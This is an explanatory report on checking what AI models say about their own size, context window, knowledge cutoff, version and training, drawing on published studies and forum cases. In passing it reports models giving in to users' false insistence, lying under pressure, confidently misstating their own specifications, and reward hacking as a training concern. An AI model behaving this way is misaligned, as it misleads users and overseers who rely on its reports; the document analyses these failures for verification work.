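Other models can help catch errors about the world that a model makes consistently. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Other models are useful in a different way for questions like "How many parameters do you have?", because the right answer depends on which model is answering.

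### Asking about a typical AI assistant

The most important control is to ask the model the same question about "a typical AI assistant" and change nothing else. The checker also asks other models about themselves. Both comparisons test whether an answer contains information specific to the model that gave it.

In another invented example, Qwen3-32B answers 70 billion parameters both for its own size and for a typical assistant's. Llama 3.1 8B and Kimi K2.5 also give 70 billion for their own sizes. That figure is 2.1 times the size of Qwen3-32B, 8.7 times that of Llama 3.1 8B and about a fourteenth of Kimi K2.5's. Someone who tested only Qwen3-32B might conclude that it can roughly estimate its own size. The other answers make it more likely that all three models are giving a general figure for large language models, which happens to be closest to Qwen3-32B's size.

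Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used this control in a large study, *Strangers to Themselves*, which tested whether models could predict their own behaviour, not whether they could state their specifications. The study had 12 model entries from six companies. Six were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, once with reasoning off and once with reasoning set to low.

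Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations, which covered behaviour such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking an airline's rules as its customer service agent. One evaluation tested *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to go along with the user. After the model correctly answered an exam question, a user insisted on a different option. They measured how often the model gave in for each exam subject and asked it to predict those rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in on any subject, but it sometimes did. Asking a model whether it would accept a false figure therefore can't replace testing it with a leading question.

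The score was the correlation, *r*, between predicted and measured rates. An *r* of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. The table gives the averages across models and evaluations.

| What the models saw | Question about itself | Question about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
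|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

When a model was given only a description, its answers about itself were almost useless. Showing it the exact questions helped, but the answers about AI agents in general were just as good, since the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could be chance. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better than the model's own prediction.

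Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour. The correlation was +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour, so the answers were hardly more accurate about the model that gave them than about the others. Giving models a record of their own past results raised the correlation to +0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached +0.28 when it made predictions from the same records. The records therefore contained useful information, but models had no advantage in reading their own.

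On evaluations where a high rate was harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. The frontier models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small advantage.

A model can't show self-knowledge if nothing about it is distinctive. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4% of the reliable variation in exam accuracy was specific to a model, because models mostly found the same subjects hard. On some of the customer service tests, the figure was about 97%, so failure there is stronger evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge. But the models saw only the start of a long interaction in those tests, which made prediction harder regardless of self-knowledge. The exact-question predictions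 added a little information beyond the average behaviour of other models, which could reflect some self-knowledge or just skill at judging the questions.

The wording of the control also affected the results. When models answered about themselves from a description, 72% of their answers were exactly zero, as if they were stating a rule. When Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the final question to a generic assistant, the share fell to 49% and the predictions became somewhat more accurate. When they also rewrote the description in the third person, the two versions were about equally accurate. A checker should therefore change only the subject of the question, for example by pairing "How many parameters do you have?" with "How many parameters does a typical AI assistant have?"

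These correlations do not apply to specifications. A developer can put a fixed number, such as a parameter count, into training examples or a prompt, while how often a model behaves a certain way emerges from many conversations. So a model that predicts its own behaviour badly could still state its context window correctly.

A checker can apply the same method to size by questioning several models with different known sizes and seeing whether each answer is closer to that model's size than to the others'. The models have to differ on the fact being tested. Many Claude models share the same context window, so any of them could pass by giving the usual figure for the family, without information about its own version.

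### Direct tests of factual self-descriptions

No large published study appears to score models' answers about parameter count or context window against published specifications. The closest evidence concerns knowledge cutoffs. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) listed the cutoff that each of 35 models stated, alongside the developer's date where there was one. They also estimated when each model's knowledge actually ran out by asking it 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and finding where its accuracy dropped.

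Developers had published a cutoff date for 23 of the models. Six of these, all from OpenAI or Meta, gave the same month as the developer. The other 17 gave an earlier date. The largest errors came from OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which gave September 2021 instead of July 2024. The remaining 12 models had no published cutoff, but all of them gave a date, which the scoring scheme above classes as a specific answer about an undisclosed field.

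One of the six matches has independent support. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also found that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023, which matches OpenAI's documentation.

The table lists one self-reported date for each model except Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has two, so it shows little about how much the answers vary. For Grok 4, the table gives October 2023 and the text gives November 2023. A saved record of every reply would show whether the model's answer changed or one of the dates is a mistake.

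The developer's date is not always the best standard either. For gpt-oss-120b, accuracy on the news questions fell sharply after September 2023, ten months before the date OpenAI gave. A checker should therefore say whether they are comparing the model's stated cutoff with the published date or a measured one.

The 6 matches out of 23 can't be used to estimate how often models' answers about their size would match. A model could in principle infer its cutoff from the latest events it can describe, but it has no similar clue to how many weights it has. A system prompt may also give the cutoff but not the size, as Opus 5's does.

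## Why models give wrong figures for their size, context window and version

When a model misstates its specifications, the figure it gives is often correct for another model. Grok 4, for example, gave its knowledge cutoff as October 2023, which is thirteen months too early but is the correct cutoff for GPT-4o. Such a match suggests where the error came from but rarely proves it.

### Recorded errors

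Knowledge cutoffs are the best documented. Most of the wrong dates in the table below come from Pęzik and colleagues. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of what models know about dated financial facts, also reports the cutoffs four models gave when asked. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B gave the same month as their developers, and GPT-5 was a month off. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered July 2024, but there was no official date to compare it with.

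*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) has the most careful record of what models say about their version. It reports 320 trials with four reasoning models through their APIs. None of the models gave its exact name, but in 314 trials they named the right family, such as Claude or Gemini. Liang (2025) describes two better-known mistakes, by GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1, in *The Identity Crisis*, a blog post for a model-testing tool, but doesn't include transcripts.

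The records for context windows and parameter counts are undated forum posts. In *Regarding max input tokens of gpt-4o-2024-08-06*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports ChatGPT's answer that a documented limit was only a plan. In *Model incorrectly says it was fine tuned from Llama 3.1 405B*, a post on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, the user nonetrix complains about this answer from a model with 3 billion parameters.

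| Model | Reported | Setting | Answer | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2026 | API | Cutoff: October 2024 | September 2024 | Qian and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | November 2025 | Direct question | Cutoff: April 2024 | January 2025 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | November 2025 | Direct question | Cutoff: July 2024 | January 2025 | Pęzik and colleagues |
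| Grok 4 | November 2025 | Direct question | Cutoff: October 2023 | November 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | November 2025 | Direct question | Cutoff: September 2021 | July 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| GPT-4o mini | November 2025 | Direct question | Cutoff: October 2021 | October 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| o4-mini | September 2025 | API | Version: Claude Instant (one trial) | o4-mini | *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* |
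| DeepSeek R1 | August 2025 | Not stated | Version: GPT-4 | DeepSeek R1 | Liang |
| GPT-4 | August 2025, about its launch in 2023 | Not stated | Version: GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Liang |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | Undated | ChatGPT | Window: 128,000 tokens is a future plan | 128,000 tokens | *Regarding max input tokens of gpt-4o-2024-08-06* |
| A 3-billion-parameter model | Undated | Not stated | Size: fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 405B | 3 billion | nonetrix |

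GPT-5's cutoff date is the only one in the table that is too late. The last two rows are weak evidence. The user in the GPT-4o thread asked ChatGPT about a model in OpenAI's API, but ChatGPT may have been running a different model, so its answer may not have been a self-description. The 3-billion-parameter model's answer gave its supposed origin, not its size, but a model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 405B would have about 405 billion parameters.

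Some recorded answers can't go in the table because there was nothing to check them against. In *How many parameters does an LLM model have?*, a thread on DeepLearning.AI's forum, a user asked Claude about the sizes of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Claude replied that the companies had not officially disclosed them, then estimated 100 to 1,000 billion parameters. Longport's *Is the new model from DeepSeek here?* (2026) describes asking DeepSeek's newly updated app about its version in February 2026. The app answered that it was probably not V4 but the last of the V3 series, or a final trial version before V4. The article had no official version name to cite, and the answer was vague enough to fit several outcomes.

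### Tracing an error to its source

Text that reaches the model along with the question is the easiest cause to confirm, because a checker can change the text and ask again. Meta's Llama models have a chat template, fixed wording that the serving software adds around each conversation. According to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), this template includes a line giving the knowledge cutoff as December 2023. That probably explains why all three Llama 3 models in Pęzik and colleagues' comparison gave the correct date.

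Qian and colleagues found evidence against the other explanation, that the models worked out the date from the events they know about. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance on financial facts from after the second quarter of 2021, and it largely stopped claiming to know those from after the first quarter of 2023. Neither date matches December 2023. A checker could settle the question by changing the template's date to, say, March 2022 and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

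The gpt-oss template also has a cutoff line, but both gpt-oss models gave September 2021 as their cutoff. The host may have left the line out, or the models may not have used it. The checker would need the exact text sent to the models to know which.

If no supplied text explains a wrong figure, the next possibility is that it belongs to a predecessor. Asking about several specifications helps, because many models can share a single figure. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Expands Context Tenfold as Zhipu Rolls Out New Model* (2026) cites a newspaper report that DeepSeek's February update raised the context window from 128,000 tokens to over a million and moved the cutoff from July 2024 to May 2025. If the updated model still gave its window as 128,000 tokens, the figure could come from its predecessor or from GPT-4o, which has a window of the same size. If it also gave its cutoff as July 2024, the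 predecessor would be the more likely source, because GPT-4o's cutoff is October 2023.

The 3-billion-parameter model in nonetrix's post seems to have given the figure for a larger model in the same family. This could happen if a developer fine-tunes several sizes of a model on the same examples, and some of those examples describe the largest one. Searching the fine-tuning data for "405B" would test this. Another user closed the discussion without posting an explanation.

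A model can also give a figure that belongs to a famous, unrelated model. O'Byrne (2026), in *Why AI Models Lie About Their Own Version*, argues that names such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 appear so often in training text that they become the most likely answer to "What version are you?" The same could happen with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, although none of the cases documented here includes that number. O'Byrne also claims that most companies leave the version out of their system prompts so that they can swap models without anyone noticing. Anthropic's published prompts do give the version, so not every company does this.

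People also give wrong figures for models, and a model can learn these mistakes from its training text and repeat them. The table by Pęzik and colleagues lists GPT-3.5 Turbo at 175 billion parameters, which is the published size of GPT-3. OpenAI does not appear to have published a size for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The same table lists Llama 4 Scout at 17 billion, which is its active parameter count, while its total is 109 billion.

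Cutoff dates show a stronger pattern. In Pęzik and colleagues' table, Grok 3, Grok 4, Amazon's Nova Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral's Ministral 8B all gave October 2023, which is GPT-4o's cutoff. Both gpt-oss models, OpenChat 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave September 2021, the cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, though Gemini also gave 2023. These answers are not necessarily all wrong. Mistral has published no cutoff for Ministral 8B, and the model's measured knowledge ends in early 2023, so October 2023 could be its real date. The two Grok models' answer appears to be wrong, because xAI gives their cutoff as November 2024 and their measured knowledge also reaches late 2024.

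These models may have learned the dates from OpenAI's models. A developer can train a model directly on another company's outputs, or on web pages where people have pasted ChatGPT's replies. Liang mentions both conversations about other models and text generated by them as sources of confusion. These routes would produce the same answers, so distinguishing them would require access to the training data or a statement from the developer. If two models gave the same unusual wrong date, one probably learned it from the other's outputs, or both learned it from the same text. A shared correct date would be weaker evidence, because any web page can state GPT-4o's correct cutoff.

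*Identity confusion*, in which a model claims to be another model or to come from another developer, can lead it to give the other model's whole set of specifications as its own. A model that answers as GPT-4o would naturally go on to give a context window of 128,000 tokens and a cutoff of October 2023. Krishna and Jain found that most models that misidentified their developer named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the borrowed figures would probably come from those companies' models.

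A checker can test for identity confusion with three sets of conversations. In the first, the checker asks only for the figure. In the second, the checker asks for the model's name and then the figure. In the third, the checker asks for the figure after the system prompt has given the model its correct name but none of its specifications. If the wrong figure appears mainly with the wrong name and becomes rare once the model has the correct name, identity confusion is the likely cause. If the figure stays the same, the model has probably learned it as a stock answer to the question. Pęzik and colleagues recorded the dates Grok gave but not the name it gave with them, so their data can't show which of these happened.

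Liang argues that a model must get its name from a system prompt, because the company only chooses the name after training. The API trials in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* are evidence against the strongest form of this claim, but hidden text could have supplied the family name in those trials, as it could have in Willison's API test of Claude Opus 4.

Sometimes the model or the user confuses two real limits. In *128K Context window is not true*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user pasted about 15,000 words into ChatGPT and found that it considered only half of them. The user then asked the model for its maximum number of tokens and took the reply as further proof that OpenAI's 128K figure was false. Another user pointed out that the limit in ChatGPT depends on the plan and was 8K for free accounts. Fifteen thousand English words are roughly 20,000 tokens, too many for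 an 8K limit but a small part of a 128K window. ChatGPT may therefore have dropped some of the text, but the model's answer about its own limit proved nothing. *Context Language Models* (2026) reports that models also misjudge a separate figure, the number of tokens a conversation has already used.

Some wrong figures match no candidate source. If a model gives its size as 100 billion parameters in one conversation and 50 billion in the next, and gives similar numbers for "a typical AI assistant", the figures are probably guesses at a plausible round number. This conclusion could be wrong if the list of candidates is incomplete, since a figure may have come from an obscure web page that the checker hasn't seen.

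In other cases, several causes fit equally well. September 2021 is a well-known cutoff, and it is also the cutoff of an earlier model from the company that made gpt-oss. The training data for gpt-oss could include that model's replies. The answer alone doesn't show which cause is responsible. Even when a stated cutoff correctly matches another model's, the reason can be unclear. In March 2026, Reuters tested Hunter Alpha, an anonymous model on the hosting service OpenRouter. The model gave May 2025 as its cutoff, the same month as DeepSeek's chatbot. DeepSeek might have made Hunter Alpha, its developer might have trained it on DeepSeek's outputs, or the two models might have the same cutoff by coincidence.

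When asked about its developer, Hunter Alpha replied, "I only know my name, my parameter scale and my context window length." A system prompt containing just those three facts would explain why it listed only them. According to Liang, OpenRouter had earlier added a default system message with the model's name to every request, after users complained that models misidentified themselves.

### Why models guess instead of abstaining

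*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models with no reliable source for their parameter count so often give a figure instead of saying they don't know. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. They define a *hallucination* as a plausible false statement, so a guess that happens to be right is still a confabulation but not a hallucination in their sense.

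Their argument begins with pretraining, and with the task of sorting plausible statements into true and false ones. A language model can do this sorting if one counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write false statements:

error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting

The full version subtracts two terms. One is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, and the other when the model is *calibrated*, which here means the total probability it gives to the likelier statements matches how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes models towards this kind of calibration.

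Models can easily tell correct statements from incorrect ones when the facts follow a pattern, as spelling does. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones if the person's birthday wasn't in its training data. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

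To estimate how common such gaps are, they use the *singleton rate*. This is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples:

singleton rate = questions answered exactly once / training examples

The idea goes back to Alan Turing and also applies to birdwatching. If 200 of a birdwatcher's 1,000 sightings are of species seen only once, about 20% of future sightings will probably be of species not yet on the list. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many don't appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model that has just finished pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

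Such a model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but pretraining teaches it to imitate its training text. People who write obituaries and biographies usually give a date of birth and seldom write that they don't know it, so the model does the same.

Post-training could correct this habit, but according to Kalai and colleagues it often doesn't, because developers try to raise their models' scores on tests that reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer with some false details.

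Suppose a model is 10% confident that its context window is 200,000 tokens. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, the guess has an expected score of

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

This is better than the 0 points for abstaining. Under this rule, any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile, however small it is.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold, *t*, and take away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. An abstention still earns 0. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the same guess has an expected score of

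0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6

Now the model does better by abstaining. In general, a guess with confidence *p* has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The paper gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, but this seems to be a mistake, since its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds.

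### How far the argument applies to a model's own specifications

The singleton rate applies well to questions about other models. "How many parameters does OpenChat 3.5 have?" is much like a question about an obscure person's birthday. The answer might appear on one web page, on many or on none, and a model will probably get it right if it appears often in the training data.

A model's own parameter count may never appear in its pretraining text. Kalai and colleagues cover such facts in the more general part of their argument, using birthdays absent from the training data as an example. But they assume in their mathematics that each question has one correct answer (apart from "I don't know"), whereas the correct answer to "How many parameters do you have?" depends on which model is answering. They acknowledge that some errors depend on "latent context" outside the prompt and the response,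 and they exclude these errors from their definition. The identity of the model is an example of such context.

The more often a person's birthday appears in the training text, the more likely a model is to get it right. But repetition can also make a model's answers about itself less accurate. If the text contains thousands of conversations in which ChatGPT correctly gives its cutoff as September 2021, a different model trained on them becomes more likely to give the same date, which is wrong for that model. The repeated dates in Pęzik and colleagues' table are consistent with this, but they don't prove it. A question that includes the model's name has the same correct answer whichever model is asked, but including the name only helps if the model has learned the answer for that name.

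The number of possible answers also matters. In the singleton version of the argument, the guaranteed minimum error rate is the singleton rate minus several terms, one of which is 2 divided by the number of wrong answers. For birthdays, this term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If a model considers only five plausible context windows, four of them are wrong and the term is 2/4, or 50 percentage points. With a singleton rate of 20%, the formula then gives a minimum below zero, so it doesn't guarantee any errors. Models can still get their context windows wrong, but this part of the theory doesn't predict how often. It also assumes that every possible answer is equally likely, whereas some window sizes are much more common than others.

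The argument about grading needs fewer changes because it only requires that a model's answer is uncertain and that guesses can earn points. The incentive to guess is especially strong for context windows, because a common size such as 128,000 tokens has a reasonable chance of being correct. But none of the ten benchmarks tests whether a model can describe itself accurately. The argument can explain a wrong context window only if the tendency to guess on exam questions, maths problems and coding tasks carries over to questions about the model. That is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't test it.

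"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no post-training. A developer can include questions about a model's size and context length in the post-training examples, so errors about them are easier to fix than errors about the birthdays of millions of obscure people.

### Whether newer models abstain more often

No published study appears to track whether newer models more often decline to state their own size or context window. The closest evidence is about news and financial facts, and it shows no steady trend.

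Pęzik and colleagues told each model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer to a news question. They measured how often each model refused to answer questions about events after its last measured knowledge boundary. The refusal rate rose from 58% for Grok 3 to 77% for Grok 4, and from 86% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it fell from 91% for Mistral Medium 3 to 83% for Mistral Medium 3.1. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 54% of the time and GPT-4o 99%, while the newer gpt-oss-120b refused only 32% of the time. These comparisons are rough because each model's boundary falls on a different date, so the questions differ too.

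Pęzik and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less likely to refuse questions about events after their training cutoff. Google's Gemma 3 models fit this pattern: the version with 4 billion parameters refused 13% of the time, and the one with 27 billion refused 46%. Other results in the same table don't fit it. Ministral 8B, for example, refused 92% of the time, more than the much larger Grok 4. How a developer trains a model to handle uncertainty may matter more than the model's size or age.

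More abstentions don't necessarily mean that a model is better at detecting gaps in its knowledge. Qian and colleagues had models choose a value for each financial fact and label each answer as known or guessed. GPT-5 labelled its answers as guesses for all 231 facts from after its measured knowledge boundary. It also did so for 46% of the 1,109 facts from before the boundary. When asked separately for only the values of these supposedly unknown facts, it got 75% right, compared with about 27% by chance. The gap was widest for stock prices, where GPT-5 labelled 5% of its answers as known but got 59% right.

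The wording of the prompt can also change how often a model claims to know something. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict each value, first with no date and then with an instruction to answer as if it were the end of the previous month. The instruction cut the share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Anyone who finds that a newer model abstains more often should therefore check that both models received the same prompt, including any date.

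## Checking a model's account of how it was trained

A model's answer about its training usually contains several claims, and some can be right while others are invented. A checker therefore has to separate them before looking anything up.

### Splitting the account into claims

The statement "I learned from web text, and then 40 contractors rated my replies" contains at least three claims: that the model learned from web text, that people rated its replies, and that there were 40 raters. Each claim goes into one of three classes.

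Some claims, such as having been pretrained on a large body of text, are true of nearly every assistant, so they reveal nothing about the particular model. The checker can find these claims by asking the same model how developers train "a typical AI assistant" and seeing which parts of the answer match its account of its own training.

A claim is *specific and checkable* if the developer has published something that would confirm or contradict it, such as a technical report. If not, the claim is *specific and uncheckable*. The label can change when the developer publishes more, so it needs a date.

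The Bard screenshot that Willison wrote about in March 2023 shows how this works. According to AppleInsider's *No, Google Bard is not trained on Gmail data* (2023), the AI researcher Kate Crawford posted it on Twitter on 21 March. It shows Bard's answer to a question about where its dataset came from. Bard ran on LaMDA, a Google language model whose pretraining data Google had described in a paper. The table compares Bard's answer, as Willison reproduced it, with the parts of the paper that he quoted.

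| Claim in Bard's answer | Class | What a checker can find |
|---|---|---|
| The data included public text and code from the web, such as Wikipedia | True of nearly every assistant | The LaMDA paper agrees |
| It included GitHub and Stack Overflow | Specific and checkable | The paper mentions programming sites but doesn't name these two in its breakdown |
| It included data from Google Search, Gmail and other Google products | Specific and uncheckable | The breakdown lists no such data, and Google denied the Gmail part, but outsiders can't inspect the data |
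| Partner companies supplied data | Specific and uncheckable | The breakdown doesn't mention any |
| The specific sources are not public | Specific and checkable | Partly wrong, since Google had published the main categories |
| Google has called the dataset "as comprehensive as possible" | Specific and checkable | A search of Google's publications could find the quotation |

The correct statement about Wikipedia makes the whole answer sound informed, but it isn't evidence for the statement about Gmail, because a model could get Wikipedia right by describing chatbots in general.

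### Bard and Gmail

Crawford wrote that she assumed the Gmail claim was "flat out wrong", because otherwise Google was "crossing some serious legal boundaries". Google's Workspace account replied that Bard was an early experiment that would make mistakes, and added, "It is not trained on Gmail data."

Willison thought the denial was credible and gave further reasons to believe it. According to the LaMDA paper, half of the pretraining data was dialogue from public forums. C4 (a collection of web pages), programming sites and English Wikipedia each supplied an eighth. The remaining eighth was split equally between other English web pages and web pages in other languages. These shares account for all 1.56 trillion words, and none of the categories is private email.

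He also argued that Google had good reasons not to train on Gmail. Researchers need to look through training data to filter it, and large technology companies tightly restrict which employees can see users' private data. A chatbot trained on email might also reveal one person's messages to another.

Some critics still had doubts. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google had fired after he leaked company information and claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said that Google had trained Bard on Gmail. He argued that the LaMDA engine also powered Gmail's autocomplete. Even if that were true, it wouldn't prove his claim, because a company can train two versions of the same model on different data.

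The fullest case against the denial came from MacKinnon (2023), in *Why won’t Google give a straight answer on whether Bard was trained*, a post for Skiff, a company that sold a rival email service. MacKinnon pointed out that Google had already trained a language model on private email. Google reported in its 2019 paper on Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in Gmail, that the training data included emails written by users. This weakens Willison's argument that Google would never train on private email. But in 2021 Google researchers used Smart Compose as an example of a model that could leak private text, so the company knew the risk of putting email into a public chatbot.

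The Register's *Google says it did not train its AI chatbot Bard* quotes a press statement in which Google said that it does not improve Bard with "personal data from your Gmail or other private apps". MacKinnon also objected that this wording covers only "personal" data and only the present, so Google could have used Gmail data earlier. The objection has some force against this statement but is weaker against the first denial, because people normally say a model "is trained on" something when they mean its past training.

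When Crawford asked whether training involved any Gmail data, Google replied in a tweet, which it later deleted, that "no private data will be used" in training "Barbs". MacKinnon saw the deletion as Google withdrawing a stronger assurance. ACS (2023), the Australian Computer Society, pointed out the misspelled product name, which could be the reason for the deletion, but according to MacKinnon, Google did not post a corrected version. The tweet used the future tense, so it didn't rule out that private data had already been used.

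The Gmail claim is very probably false. The LaMDA breakdown and Google's direct denial count against it, and the critics found no document showing that Gmail data went into Bard. The breakdown isn't conclusive because it describes LaMDA's pretraining, and Google may have used other data when it turned LaMDA into Bard. Crawford complained that outside researchers had no way to know what Bard or GPT-4 was trained on, and this is still a fair objection to relying on a company's word.

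Bard's own answers aren't evidence for either side. MacKinnon accepted this, and Google wrote in its FAQ that Bard "does not have the ability to determine these facts". By May 2023 Bard was refusing to answer Crawford's original question, but when MacKinnon asked whether it had ever seen a real Gmail, it replied that it had "a massive dataset of Gmail emails". The refusal had blocked one wording of the question without giving the model a correct answer.

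### The stock account and where it comes from

Bard's answer was about data. When asked about method, models often give a stock four-part account: pretraining, fine-tuning on replies that people wrote, training a *reward model* to score replies as people would, and reinforcement learning to get higher scores.

This closely matches how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the predecessor to ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good replies to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on these replies, using about 13,000 training prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several replies to the same prompt from best to worst. The researchers trained the reward model on these rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to predict which reply a contractor would prefer.

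In the last step, the model wrote replies to about 31,000 more prompts, this time without human labels. The reward model scored the replies, and an algorithm called *proximal policy optimization* (PPO) adjusted the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

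Researchers used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, and others later applied it to summarizing text, before Ouyang and colleagues used it to train InstructGPT. ChatGPT was trained with InstructGPT's version of the method, so many articles about chatbots describe these steps. A model trained on those articles can repeat that description whether or not its own developer followed the steps.

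Specific numbers can show that a model's account of its training is borrowed. If the account of a model other than InstructGPT includes 40 contractors or 13,000 demonstrations, those details probably come from descriptions of InstructGPT. The general outline is much harder to trace because so many texts contain it.

### Recipes that differ

Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models in much the same way as InstructGPT, but added a method called *rejection sampling*. The model writes several replies to a prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the developer fine-tunes the model on that reply. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta used only rejection sampling in the early rounds and later added PPO. Meta sampled replies only from its largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller ones on that model's selected replies. One of the smaller models could truthfully answer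 that human feedback shaped its training, but this would leave out that it had learned from a larger model.

For Llama 3, Meta kept the reward model and rejection sampling but dropped PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) notes that many of the replies used for supervised fine-tuning came from models, although the stock account says people wrote them. Meta then used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, it reduces this quantity:

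loss = −log σ(β × [log(*p*₁/*q*₁) − log(*p*₂/*q*₂)])

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities the model now gives the preferred and rejected replies, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities it gave them before this stage. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, which Meta set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. At the start the probabilities have not changed, so the loss is 0.693. If the model doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.626.

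DPO needs no reward model to score new replies, because its formula uses the preferences directly. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computing power and performed better. The review contrasts Llama 3 with models that use RLHF, but other writers use "RLHF" for any training on human preferences. So whether Llama 3 is right to say it was trained with RLHF depends partly on how the term is defined.

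DeepSeek's reasoning models differ even more from the stock account. For some questions, a simple program can replace the reward model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the example of maths problems where the model must put its final answer in a box. A program can then compare that answer with the correct one. For programming problems, a program runs the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek still used a reward model for tasks such as creative writing, where no rule can decide which reply is better.

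The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the V3 base model using only rule-based rewards. As *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) explains, the model earned one kind of reward for correct answers and another for replies in the required format. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares a group of answers to the same question. If two out of eight answers to a maths problem are correct and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25. The correct answers score above average and become more likely, while the other six become less likely.

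R1-Zero was trained without human demonstrations or a learned reward model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying that it left out the reward model because large-scale training could lead to *reward hacking*, where a model produces replies that score well without being good. A claim by R1-Zero that it had learned from people's rankings of its replies would therefore be false.

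The answer is less clear for R1 itself. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists four stages of training. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on selected examples of long reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning with rules for accuracy, format and consistent use of one language. In the third stage, it fine-tuned the model again on about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others. DeepSeek added rewards from preference models, for helpfulness and safety, only in the fourth stage.

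The Allen Institute for AI also used automatic checks to train its Tülu 3 models, in a stage after supervised fine-tuning and DPO that it called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A Tülu 3 model's account of its training would therefore omit this stage if it mentioned only human preferences.

*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that developers can train a reward model on feedback from people or from an AI system. In 2022, Anthropic published a method that uses AI feedback, called constitutional AI. A model provided the preferences about harmlessness by comparing pairs of replies according to written principles, while people still provided the preferences about helpfulness. A model trained this way could correctly mention RLHF, but the term wouldn't show that the harmlessness preferences came from a model.

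| Model | Source of rewards or preferences | Is "I was trained with RLHF" true? |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Human rankings, through a reward model | Yes |
| Llama 2 chat models | Human preferences, through a reward model | Yes, though the smaller ones also learned from the largest |
| Llama 3 | Human preferences, through a reward model and DPO | Only if the term includes DPO |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rules that check answers and format | No |
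| DeepSeek-R1 | Rules, with preference models added in the last stage | Only if people supplied the preferences |

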